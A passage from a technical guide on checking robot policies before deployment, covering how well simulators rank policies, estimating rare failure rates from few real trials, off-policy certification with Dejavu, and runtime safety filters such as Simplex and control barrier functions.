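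A simulator can also rank the difficulty of conditions incorrectly. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced performance most, followed by changes in object position. VLA-Arena reversed these two. A team relying on it would have focused on object positions and underestimated the effect of unfamiliar objects. REALM ranked all four types of change in the correct order.

Extra training on simulated demonstrations helps only in moderation. With ten demonstrations per task, REALM's average rank correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875. With twenty, the simulator reproduced the effects of the different changes less well than with none, probably because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulated scenes. The training also lowered some policies' success on some tasks, even as it made the rankings more accurate. This matters for a safety review because the extra training changes the policy.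 If the team installs the original on the robot, the simulated score comes from a slightly different policy.

A bigger obstacle to applying these results to simulation-trained policies is that the policies in the arm studies had learned mainly from real recordings, so they had little opportunity to exploit the simulator's faults. Kadian's policies had each trained in Habitat for 500 million steps, and they learned to exploit the sliding. A simulator that correctly ranks policies trained mainly on real recordings may still overrate policies trained in simulation. The comparison should therefore include policies trained in the simulator under test.

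### Simulators that generate video

Learned world models, which are neural-network simulators like the Doom imitation described earlier, can also test robot policies. The network receives the current camera images and the robot's next movements and generates video of what would happen. The policy uses the generated video to choose the next movements, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to model the objects or measure friction, which makes the approach attractive for cloth, liquids and other things that physics engines handle badly.

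The video only has to look plausible, so if a gripper closes just beside a cup, the network may still show the cup rising with it. Jain and colleagues tested Ctrl-World, an openly available world model, and had people score the videos. The videos often showed made-up events when the robot touched objects, which made them hard to score. The MMRV was 0.22, meaning that the simulated scores put the average policy in the wrong order relative to another policy whose real score differed by 22 points.

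Jain and colleagues acknowledge that world models have shown promising results in narrower settings, including an evaluation of Google's Gemini Robotics policies inside the company's video model, Veo. They conclude that openly available models are not yet reliable enough for varied real tasks. However, they tested only one such model, from 2025, so their conclusion may not apply to newer or private models.

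Generated video also needs a person or program to judge whether the task succeeded, whereas a physics engine records exactly where the cup is. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that AI systems write for robots, cites a comparison of thirteen automatic judges of robot-arm tasks. The best judge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77.

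Errors this frequent would hide a low failure rate. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of runs and the judge is right 77% of the time on both successes and failures. The judge would report failures in $0.01 \times 0.77 + 0.99 \times 0.23 \approx 23.5\%$ of runs, compared with 23% for a policy that never fails. Such a judge can still separate a good policy from a terrible one, but telling a 1% failure rate from zero would take thousands of runs and very precise knowledge of the judge's error rates.

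### What a high correlation allows

A simulator with a high correlation and a low MMRV is useful for choosing which policies to test in real trials. The warehouse team could discard the weakest forty of fifty candidates without risking damage in real trials. It could also use the simulator to look for conditions worth testing in reality, as Li and colleagues did with the gift paper. Like Jain and colleagues, they say that their simulators complement real evaluation and do not replace it.

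**Correlation and MMRV do not give a failure rate.** Correlation stays the same if every simulated score is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. If four policies succeed in 99, 98, 97 and 96% of simulated runs and in 90, 80, 70 and 60% of real ones, the correlation is exactly 1 and the MMRV is 0. But the best policy fails in 10% of real runs, ten times its 1% failure rate in simulation.

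Real results also show that simulated success rates can correlate strongly with real ones and still be far off. In a version of SIMPLER that averages over many backgrounds and lighting conditions, the correlation for picking up a drinks can was 0.960. Yet one of the policies, Octo-Base, succeeded in 0.6% of those simulated runs and 29.3% of the real ones. The simulator underestimated the success rate in this case, but the correlation doesn't show the direction of the error. Combining simulated and real runs to estimate a failure rate requires other methods, such as SureSim, which belong to the next stage of the work.

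**The correlation rests on very few policies.** Each policy supplies one data point, so more runs make its score more precise but don't add points. With five policies and a measured correlation of 0.9, the approximate 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Ranawaka and colleagues compared only three kinds of policy on their three harder tasks. If simulated and real scores were unrelated, three policies would still produce a correlation above 0.9 about 14% of the time (assuming normally distributed scores). High correlations on several tasks are more convincing than a high correlation on one, but the advantage is smaller when the same policies appear in each task.

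The choice of policies matters as much as their number. Three of Li and colleagues' six policies were versions of one model, including one from the start of its training. A nearly untrained policy does badly both in simulation and on the real system, which raises the correlation, as policy D did in the warehouse example. But a team choosing between two good candidates needs to know how well the simulator ranks good policies.

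Real scores are uncertain too. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over 20 runs has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Some apparent mistakes in a simulator's ranking will therefore be due to chance in the real trials. Automation can reduce this uncertainty by making it easier to run more trials. Zhou and colleagues' AutoEval system automatically resets the scene and scores a robot arm's attempts, completing about 500 real runs a day with around three human interventions.

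**The correlation may not hold for newer policies.** SIMPLER's simulated scores had an average correlation with real ones of 0.924 in 2024, but only 0.402 in *A Practical Recipe*, which tested newer policies. The later study also used a different robot and different tasks, which may explain part of the drop. Zhou and colleagues compared SIMPLER with real trials on a third type of robot and found that SIMPLER's errors affected some policies more than others and led to inconsistent rankings. A team therefore can't rely on a correlation published for someone else's robot, and it should repeat the comparison when the policy's design, the sensors or the task changes.

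**The correlation reveals little about rare harm.** All these studies compare task success or progress, not safety. Suppose warehouse policy E touches a person once in 2,000 shifts and policy F once in 100,000. In 20 real shifts each, probably neither will touch anyone. Both observed contact rates will then be zero, so the correlation formula will divide zero by zero, and running more simulated shifts won't change that.

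Near misses are more frequent than contacts, so the team could compare those, for example by using the smallest distance to a dummy in each run. That would test whether the simulator predicts close approaches, but not whether close approaches and contacts have the same causes. A failed sensor, for instance, may cause a contact without any earlier near misses.

A footnote in Li and colleagues' results shows how a success score can hide danger. The operators stopped testing the barely trained policy after two real attempts to open and close drawers because it might have damaged the robot. The table lists its real score as 0, the same score a policy would have received for standing still in front of the drawer.

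### Checking a validation claim

A claim that "the simulator has been validated" should include the details below. Some legal rules also require evidence that a simulator is credible, and these details are a sensible start toward providing it.

| The claim should state | Reason |
|---|---|
| How many policies the team compared, and how they differ | Versions of one model are weaker evidence than independent designs |
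| Whether any of them trained in this simulator | Only those had the chance to exploit its faults |
| The range of real scores, and the result without the worst policy | One very bad policy can produce most of the correlation |
| The number of real runs per policy and condition | Chance in the real scores can hide or imitate simulator errors |
| $r$, rank correlation and MMRV, with confidence intervals | Each measure misses mistakes that another one catches |
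| Which policies the team used to tune the simulator | A score on those same policies is too high |
| Whether the tested policy is identical to the one for installation | Extra training on simulated data changes the policy |
| The result for each site, task and condition | A good average can hide a condition where the ranking fails |
| What the score counts, and who or what judged it | Success rates omit harm, and automatic judges make errors |
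| The average difference between simulated and real scores | Correlation doesn't show whether the simulator is too optimistic |
| The date, and the versions of the simulator, robot and policies | The result may not apply after any of them changes |

A team can answer several of these questions at once with a scatter plot that has one labelled point per policy. Drawing it takes only the numbers already needed to calculate a correlation.

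## Estimating the real failure rate from few real trials

Once the warehouse team has chosen a policy, it needs to know how often that policy fails on the real floor. Even a simulator that ranks policies perfectly can't provide this failure rate, so some of the evidence has to come from runs on the real machine. These runs are slow and possibly dangerous, so much of the statistical work on this problem is about getting more information from each one.

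### What a clean record proves

Suppose the vehicle completes $n$ independent shifts without touching anyone. If the true contact rate is $p$ per shift, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The team can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate it can't rule out is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure raises the limit by more than half.

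| Independent runs | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) says that most robotics studies report 20 to 40 trials per policy. Thirty runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%. Confirming that the vehicle meets its limit of 0.001 contacts per shift would take about 3,000 shifts without a contact, which is nearly three years for one vehicle working three shifts a day.

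A good policy can easily fail this test. If its true contact rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 shifts without a contact. To have a 90% chance, it would need a rate about 28 times lower than the limit. If the team plans from the start to allow one contact, it needs about 4,700 shifts.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. Thirty runs on one dry morning sample the vehicle's sensor noise thirty times but the floor's condition only once, so they provide very little evidence about wet days. The bound covers only the mix of conditions from which the team drew its runs, so a fair test draws runs at random from the whole operating domain.

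Choosing the best of several candidates can also bias the estimate. If ten candidates each fail in 10% of runs and the team gives each of them 30 trials, there is a 35% chance that at least one will have no failures. A team that then reports only that candidate repeats the mistake of picking the best simulated score. Engineers make a similar mistake when they fix a fault after a failure and continue the same count, because the repaired policy is a new policy and its trials have to be counted from zero.

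### How far automated cars would have to drive

For failures as rare as road deaths, this calculation requires an impractical amount of testing. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do no worse. Dividing 3 by the death rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

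This is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure the rate itself, and how many to show an improvement on human drivers.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, given a test without any such event | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
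| The rate, to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distance in the middle row depends on the number of events observed. After $x$ events, the relative error of the estimated rate is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$, so an error of 20% requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving to observe. The distance in the last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, that distance would grow to 215 billion miles.

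Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because they are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. But that rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, and many injuries and crashes go unreported.

The time needed depends on the size of the fleet. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. Fleets have since grown enough to make that distance realistic. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that the robotaxi company Waymo has driven 271 million miles without a driver. By the company's own count, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance.

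The total is very close to RAND's 275 million miles, but the distance alone doesn't settle the question about deaths, because RAND's figure assumes that nobody dies during the test and that the policy stays the same. A company that updates its software along the way spreads the miles over several policies, and the latest may have driven only a small part of them.

Crashes are common enough to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. That is roughly 64 Waymo crashes, which gives a random error of about 25%, far too small to explain the difference. The comparison is fair only if the human drivers faced similar roads and traffic.

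Cars drive this many miles only once they are among the public, so the strongest evidence about rare harm comes after people have been exposed to it. This is one reason to release cars in stages, with a test at each stage.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

The method that Badithela and colleagues developed, SureSim, uses simulated runs to get more information from a small number of real ones. It applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique in which a few true measurements correct a large number of cheap predictions. The team draws many test situations at random and runs the policy in all of them in simulation. It then picks a few of the same situations at random and repeats them on the real machine. If $Y_i$ is the real score in situation $i$, $f_i$ the simulated score, $n$ the number of situations with both and $N$ the number with only a simulated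 score, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{paired}} (Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{\text{all } i} f_i}_{\text{simulated average}} .$$

Suppose the warehouse vehicle completes 88% of 1,000 simulated routes. The team drives ten of these routes for real, and the vehicle completes seven of them, compared with nine in simulation. The correction is $(7-9)/10 = -0.20$, so the estimated real success rate is $0.88 - 0.20 = 0.68$, or 68%. The ten real runs alone would give 70%. The estimate is slightly lower because the ten routes happened to be easier than average in simulation, at 90% against 88%, and the formula corrects for that difference.

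The main benefit is a narrower confidence interval. With enough simulated runs, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction, so it depends on how much $Y - f$ varies. With real trials alone, it would depend on how much $Y$ varies.

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and puts them on a plate or in a box. Partial successes scored between 0 and 1. One policy had learned only to pick up a tomato, and the test measured how well it handled other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Each estimate used 60 paired evaluations.

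| Policy and test | Average real score | Correlation of paired scores | Variance of real score | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Halving the variance would ideally halve the number of trials, but the actual saving was about half that. One reason is that an interval with a strict guarantee must allow for differences between −1 and 1, a wider range than a single score has.

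The last row shows how a poor simulator removes the gain. The variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y-f) = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + \operatorname{Var}(f) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f).$$

If simulated and real scores are unrelated, the last term is zero, and subtracting the simulated score only adds noise. Running more simulations makes the simulated average more precise but leaves the correction just as uncertain. A team can check for this problem by comparing the two variances on its first paired runs, before it builds thousands of simulated scenes.

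This result is particularly discouraging for safety work, because a policy nearly ready for deployment will usually succeed, as π0 did in the last test, and that leaves hardly any variation for the simulator to predict. If the warehouse team does 60 paired runs and neither the real nor the simulated vehicle touches anyone, the rule of three says the two could still disagree in up to 5% of runs. Additional simulations can't lower that figure. SureSim is a good way to estimate an average success rate, but it adds very little evidence about rare harm.

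The guarantee also requires the simulated situations to come from the same population as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues made digital copies of about 120 real objects for the paired runs. They took the extra objects from an existing library because no large collection of real objects with matching digital models exists. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the copies and 0.772 on the library objects. If the library objects are harder, the estimate of the real score is too low by about 0.05. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which applies the same kind of estimator to precise robot-arm tasks, builds its simulated scenes from three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes.

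### Looking at the results before the trial ends

SureSim's interval is valid when the team fixes the number of real runs in advance. In practice, people check the results every evening and want to stop as soon as the results are good enough. Each check makes it more likely that the results will look good by chance at least once. If a team recalculates an ordinary 95% interval every day, the interval will therefore miss the true value at some point in more than 5% of projects.

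A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of bounds, one for each number of runs, that are all correct at once with 95% probability. The team can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026), a short note with synthetic examples, combines such sequences with simulated runs.

One way to construct a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler betting against a claim. The claim is that the average cost per run is $m$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gambler starts with a capital of 1, chooses a stake $\lambda_n$ before each run, and gains if the cost $Y_n$ turns out lower than $m$:

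$$K_n = K_{n-1}\,\big(1 + \lambda_n (m - Y_n)\big).$$

If the average is $m$, the game is fair, and a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the capital reaches 20, the team can reject the claim that the average is $m$ with 95% confidence, however often it has checked. The upper bound on the average cost is the highest $m$ that the team has not yet rejected.

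If the claim is that the vehicle fails in 10% of runs, the largest possible stake multiplies the capital by 1.11 after each clean run. The capital then passes 20 after 29 clean runs, in line with the rule of three, but a single failure reduces it to zero permanently. With half that stake, a failure only halves the capital, so the gambler can recover. However, each clean run then multiplies the capital by only 1.056, so it takes 56 runs without a failure to reach 20.

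### Scoring a new policy on an old policy's data

Plain trials and SureSim both require running the new policy on the real machine before anyone knows whether it is safe. Dejavu, a method Tangri and Calliess published in November 2026, avoids this if an older policy (the incumbent) already runs the machine safely. It scores the new policy (the candidate) using only the incumbent's records, an approach called off-policy evaluation.

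The calculation uses importance weights to estimate the candidate's near-miss rate from the incumbent's records, without letting the candidate drive. Suppose that when the incumbent vehicle meets a slow pallet truck, it overtakes in 10% of cases and waits in 90%. In 1,000 such meetings, its 100 overtakes lead to 5 near misses and its 900 waits lead to 9. The candidate would overtake in 20% of cases, so each recorded overtake gets a weight of $20/10 = 2$ and each wait a weight of $80/90 \approx 0.89$. The weighted total is $5 \times 2 + 9 \times 0.89 \approx 18$ near misses per 1,000 meetings, compared with 14 for the incumbent.

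A run with many decisions needs the product of all the weights so far. With $\pi$ for the incumbent and $\tilde\pi$ for the candidate, the weight after step $t$ is

$$\rho_{0:t} = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)} .$$

Such products can become enormous. If each of 100 steps has a weight of only 1.05, the product is 131, and one unusual run can dominate the whole estimate. Dejavu therefore caps the product at a value $\rho_{\max}$, which was about 2.7 in the experiments. The re-weighted cost of a run of $H$ steps is

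$$X = \sum_{t<H} \gamma_c^{\,t}\, \min(\rho_{0:t},\, \rho_{\max})\, c_t .$$

The full procedure has five steps.

1. The incumbent does its normal work while the team records its situations, actions and costs.
2. The team trains a candidate in simulation, starting from the incumbent and penalising large departures from the incumbent's behaviour. It then freezes the candidate. It must not use the current incumbent's records to train or choose the candidate.
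3. The software calculates $X$ for every recorded run.
4. A confidence sequence turns these values into an upper bound on the candidate's average cost, plus an allowance for costs after the recording stops. If the total is at or below the cost limit $\ell$, the candidate replaces the incumbent.
5. If the total is above the limit, the team collects more runs of the incumbent, up to a maximum, or gives up on the candidate. It can reuse the records to test the next one.

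The simulator is used only in the second step. A bad simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need a lot of data to pass, but it doesn't make the test less reliable.

### One error budget for all later updates

A team that updates its policy every month has another problem. If each test has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe policy, the combined allowance reaches 100% after 20 tests. Dejavu instead fixes one budget $\alpha$ for the whole life of the system and gives test number $k$, counting from zero, a share of

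$$\frac{\alpha}{(k+1)(k+2)} .$$

The shares are a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on of $\alpha$, so their total never exceeds $\alpha$ however many tests follow. With these shares alone, the allowance for later tests would be so small that hardly any candidate could pass. Dejavu therefore carries the share of a successful test over to the next one. In an unbroken run of successes, the allowance per test settles at about $0.65\,\alpha$ instead of shrinking to zero. Tangri and Calliess prove that the probability of ever deploying a policy that breaks the cost limit is at most $\alpha$ plus the probability that the original incumbent was unsafe.

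### How much data a test needs

The amount of data depends mostly on the slack $s$, the distance between the candidate's average re-weighted cost and the limit. Write $w_X$ for the largest possible value of $X$, $\sigma$ for its standard deviation, and $\Gamma = w_X - \ell$ for the headroom when there is no allowance for later costs. For a test with error level $\alpha$, the expected number of runs is at least

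$$2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\;\max\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\Big),\; \frac{\Gamma}{s}\right), \qquad \kappa = \frac{w_X+\Gamma}{2\Gamma},$$

and, with a well-chosen fixed stake, at most

$$4\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\kappa\Big)\max\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2},\; \frac{\Gamma}{s}\right).$$

With $w_X = 100$, a limit of 10, a slack of 5, a standard deviation of 10 and an error level of 0.05, the headroom is 90 and $\kappa$ is about 1.06. The variance term is $1 + 100/25 = 5$ and the headroom term is $90/5 = 18$, so the larger headroom term sets the bounds. The lower bound is $2 \times 3.0 \times 18 \approx 108$ runs and the upper bound is about 220. If the candidate is only half as far below the limit (a slack of 2.5), both bounds double.

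The upper figure is optimistic because it assumes the ideal stake for the candidate's slack and spread, which a real team doesn't know beforehand. Dejavu adjusts its stakes as data arrive, but Tangri and Calliess have not worked out how much more data this takes than the ideal stake would.

Checking a strict limit on a rare event takes far more runs. Suppose each warehouse shift counts as one run, with a cost of 1 for a contact and no discounting, and the cap on the weights is again 2.7. If the limit is 0.001 and the candidate's true rate is 0.0005, the lower bound on the number of shifts needed is about 33,000. Thirty vehicles working three shifts a day would complete that many in about a year. These would be ordinary working shifts with the trusted policy in charge, so collecting the data would add no risk.

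### Results on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks. A running robot had to keep below a speed limit, a small vehicle had to reach a goal without entering hazard areas, and an agent had to cross a frozen lake on a grid while avoiding icy tiles. The "real" environment was also simulated, with different motor strength, mass and friction-like damping in the first two tasks and less reliable movement on the lake. They deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic and repeated every experiment with 20 random seeds.

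| Method | Where new policies come from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) | Learns directly in the "real" environment | Highest reward, but often broke the cost limit |
| SPiDR | Trains in randomised simulators and deploys without a test | Kept within the limit, with less reward than Dejavu |
| High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI) | Learns from some of the "real" data and tests on the rest | Kept within the limit but barely improved |
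| Dejavu | Trains in simulation and tests on the incumbent's data | Met its safety guarantee, with the most reward of the safe methods |

On the running task, Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million "real" steps, or about 9,600 runs of 1,000 steps, for at most 50 tests. SPiDR officially used none, but the researchers had tuned its penalty weight in the "real" environment and did not count those trials.

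The experiments allowed a 10% chance that at least one policy over a system's lifetime would break the limit. Twenty seeds are too few to confirm this figure, because even 20 lifetimes without a violation would only show that the rate is below about 14%, by the same arithmetic as for the warehouse shifts. Support for the guarantee therefore comes mainly from the proof, which depends on its assumptions.

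### When the assumptions fail

Dejavu needs a safe existing policy, so it cannot help with the first policy on a new machine. In the experiments, the researchers certified the initial policy by running it in the "real" environment. A human driver is difficult to use in place of an existing policy because the weights require the probability that the driver would have braked, which nobody can state.

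The old policy must also sometimes take the actions the new policy would take. If the old policy always brakes two metres before a person and the new one brakes at half a metre, the records contain no late braking, and reweighting them cannot show what it would do. A conventional controller that always gives the same command in the same situation has this problem with every new policy that differs from it, so the team would first have to add some harmless randomness to its commands.

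Poor overlap is dangerous because it makes the candidate look safer than it is. The estimate leaves out any harm from actions that never occur in the records, and capping the weights leaves out still more harm. A simple check is to compute the average weight, which is exactly 1 with full overlap and no cap. A lower average shows that the estimate is missing part of the candidate's behaviour.

In the experiments this average, which Tangri and Calliess call the retained mass, was 0.80 on the running task, 0.92 on the navigation task and 0.98 on the lake, so the assumption behind the proof did not hold exactly in any of them. If it were 0.80 at every step, the estimated cost could be too low by up to 20, on a task with a cost limit of 5. The actual error was probably much smaller, because the weights have little time to drift in the early steps, which count most. A reviewer should still ask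 for this number and treat a value well below 1 as a reason to distrust the certificate.

Good overlap is harder to achieve over long runs. An eight-hour shift with ten decisions a second has 288,000 steps, and the product of the weights will hit the cap unless the two policies are almost identical. The team could score short episodes instead, such as each approach to a person. But this introduces another error, because a faster candidate would begin those approaches at a higher speed than the incumbent did.

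The lifetime guarantee covers any number of updates, but only if conditions stay the same between them. The proof assumes independent runs with fixed starting conditions and fixed dynamics, and Tangri and Calliess name continuous operation and changing environments as open problems. Records from a dry summer, for example, can't be used to certify a candidate for a wet autumn. Wear and changes in how people behave around the vehicles cause the same problem.

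Finally, the test limits only the average cost, so a policy can pass it and still cause a rare catastrophe. In the example with a cost limit of 10, a catastrophe that has a cost of 100 and happens in one run out of 10,000 adds only 0.01 to the average, and 220 runs have about a 2% chance of containing one. The certificate would be correct, since the average cost is below the limit, but the vehicle would still cause the catastrophe sooner or later.

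The team can give the worst harms their own cost and limit, but then it needs tens of thousands of runs, as in the warehouse calculation. Weighting a catastrophe a thousand times more heavily in the shared total doesn't avoid this, because it also raises the largest possible cost, and the data needed grows with that cost. For harm that is both rare and severe, a team will seldom have enough data before deployment to rely on the policy alone.

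## Restricting what the policy may do on the real system

Even if a team can't show that its policy rarely fails, it can limit the harm from each failure by restricting what the policy does on the real machine. These restrictions block or change some of the policy's commands before they reach the motors. The simplest is a fixed speed cap, and the most elaborate recalculate a safe command many times a second. Elaborate restrictions interfere less with the task, but they depend on an accurate model of the machine, working sensors and enough time to react.

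### Caps, operating domains and emergency stops

A cap is a fixed limit on speed, force or position. In *Agentic RSR*, the software that enforces the robot's caps also checks the coordinate frames and camera calibration. Without such a check, the boundary of the safe workspace could be 20 centimetres from where the engineer intended.

Speed caps are especially effective because the braking distance, $v^2/(2a)$ for speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, grows with the square of the speed. If the floor allows the warehouse vehicle to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 0.8 metres to stop from 2 metres per second but only 0.2 metres from 1 metre per second. A speed cap helps whatever caused the policy's mistake, and anyone can check it with a tape measure and a stopwatch, but it also slows the vehicle in empty aisles.

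The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the policy may act, such as "dry indoor floors, loads under 500 kilograms, no public access". *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the conditions under which a system should never have a specified kind of failure. This requirement is stricter than a limit on expected cost.

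A team can use the operating domain to keep the policy out of untested conditions, but someone or something has to notice when conditions change. The warehouse vehicle's sensors can't detect dust until the wheels slip, so the operator could require a hard-braking test in an empty aisle before each shift and keep the vehicle parked if it brakes too weakly.

An emergency stop activates when a person presses a button or a sensor detects an obstacle. It suits machines that are safe when they stand still, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a two-legged robot may fall over if its motors lose power.

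A stop button also depends on how quickly a person presses it. If a supervisor needs one second to notice the danger and react, a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second travels 2 metres before the brakes engage. Handing the controls to a person takes longer, because that person has to understand the situation before steering. If the handover takes three seconds, the vehicle travels 6 metres. It is therefore safer for the vehicle to stop by itself before calling for help.

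### Switching to a simple controller

The Simplex design generalises the emergency stop. It is a classic form of runtime assurance, a field with technical standards of its own. Engineers originally proposed Simplex for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three parts:

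- a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, which in this case is the learned policy;
- a safe controller, which typically brings the machine to a halt or uses classical control methods;
- a monitor that switches between them.

The safe controller only has to maintain or restore safety, not do the policy's job, so it can be simple enough to verify (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026). In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor returns control to the policy once the machine is safe and stable.

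It is hard to switch away from the policy early enough. Suppose the monitor checks the warehouse vehicle every tenth of a second. The vehicle may travel another 0.2 metres before the next check and then needs 0.8 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch while the person is still at least 1 metre away. More complex machines need reachability analysis, which calculates the states the machine could reach in the near future. The software must finish this calculation in time to act on it.

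Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, place the switching boundary inside the true safety limit for the same reason. The buffer allows for delays in computation, communication, sensing and motors. They tested their design on a four-legged robot. A policy trained in simulation, with randomised delays and friction, was unsafe when it ran alone on the real robot. Their own policy, which kept learning on the robot with a physics-based controller as backup, stayed safe even when the researchers kicked the robot, pushed it sideways or dropped a load of about 4 pounds on its back. Videos and plots of 15-second runs support this result but don't give a failure rate.

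A backup controller can fail too. Mao and colleagues also compared several designs on simulated rough ground with patches of ice. The robot fell with one earlier backup design and hit an obstacle with another. Their own backup controller, which updates its physics model from the latest sensor readings each time it takes over, completed the route in 55.5 seconds alone and in 45.3 seconds together with the learned policy. They argue that earlier designs assume the backup is safe, which is a problem when real conditions differ greatly from the model. The warehouse vehicle's backup has the same weakness if an engineer verified it only for a clean floor.

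### Changing the command as little as possible

Switching to a backup interrupts the task completely, even if a slight change of speed would have been enough. A safety filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the one the policy requested. It uses a function $h(x)$ of the machine's state $x$ that is positive inside the safety limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. A common version solves this problem at every step:

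$$u = \arg\min_{u'} \|u' - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u') \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command $u'$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. $h$ may fall quickly far from the limit, but it must fall more slowly as it gets closer, and it may not fall at all at the limit. If there is always a command that satisfies this condition, $h$ is called a control barrier function.

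Suppose $h$ is the vehicle's distance in metres from a boundary around a person, the command is the vehicle's speed, and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. The condition then limits the speed to at most $h$ metres per second. If the policy outputs 2 metres per second when the vehicle is 1.5 metres from the boundary, the filter lowers the speed to 1.5. It would leave a command of 0.3 unchanged.

This simple version treats the vehicle as if it could change speed instantly. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) designed filters for simulated aircraft and discussed two easy ways to account for the limits of engines and control surfaces. Engineers can clip the filtered command to what the aircraft can deliver, or relax the safety condition when no available command satisfies it, but either way they lose the formal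 guarantee.

### How Guardrails works

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by building the filter around a manoeuvre that the machine can perform. The filter, called Guardrails, works in five steps.

1. **Define the limits.** The function $h(x)$ measures the margin to the nearest limit, such as the aircraft's height above a minimum altitude. If there are several limits, the smallest margin counts.
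2. **Choose a backup manoeuvre.** For the aircraft, this is a level turn of 180 degrees. For the warehouse vehicle, it could be full braking.
3. **Define where the manoeuvre should end.** A second function, $h_b(x)$, is zero or positive in states where the machine can stay safe indefinitely, such as when the aircraft has completed its turn or the vehicle is standing still.
4. **Predict the manoeuvre.** The software repeatedly simulates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now and ran for $T$ seconds.
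5. **Blend the commands.** The closer the predicted manoeuvre comes to a limit, the more weight the backup command gets.

If $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the predicted state after $\theta$ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, the fourth step gives

$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{\min_{0\le\theta\le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big),\; h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big)\Big\}.$$

The safe set contains every state where $h_I$ is at least zero. From any such state, the backup manoeuvre stays within all the limits and ends somewhere safe. A vehicle one centimetre from a wall at full speed has not crossed a limit, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer stop in time.

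The fifth step uses a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{policy}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)} .$$

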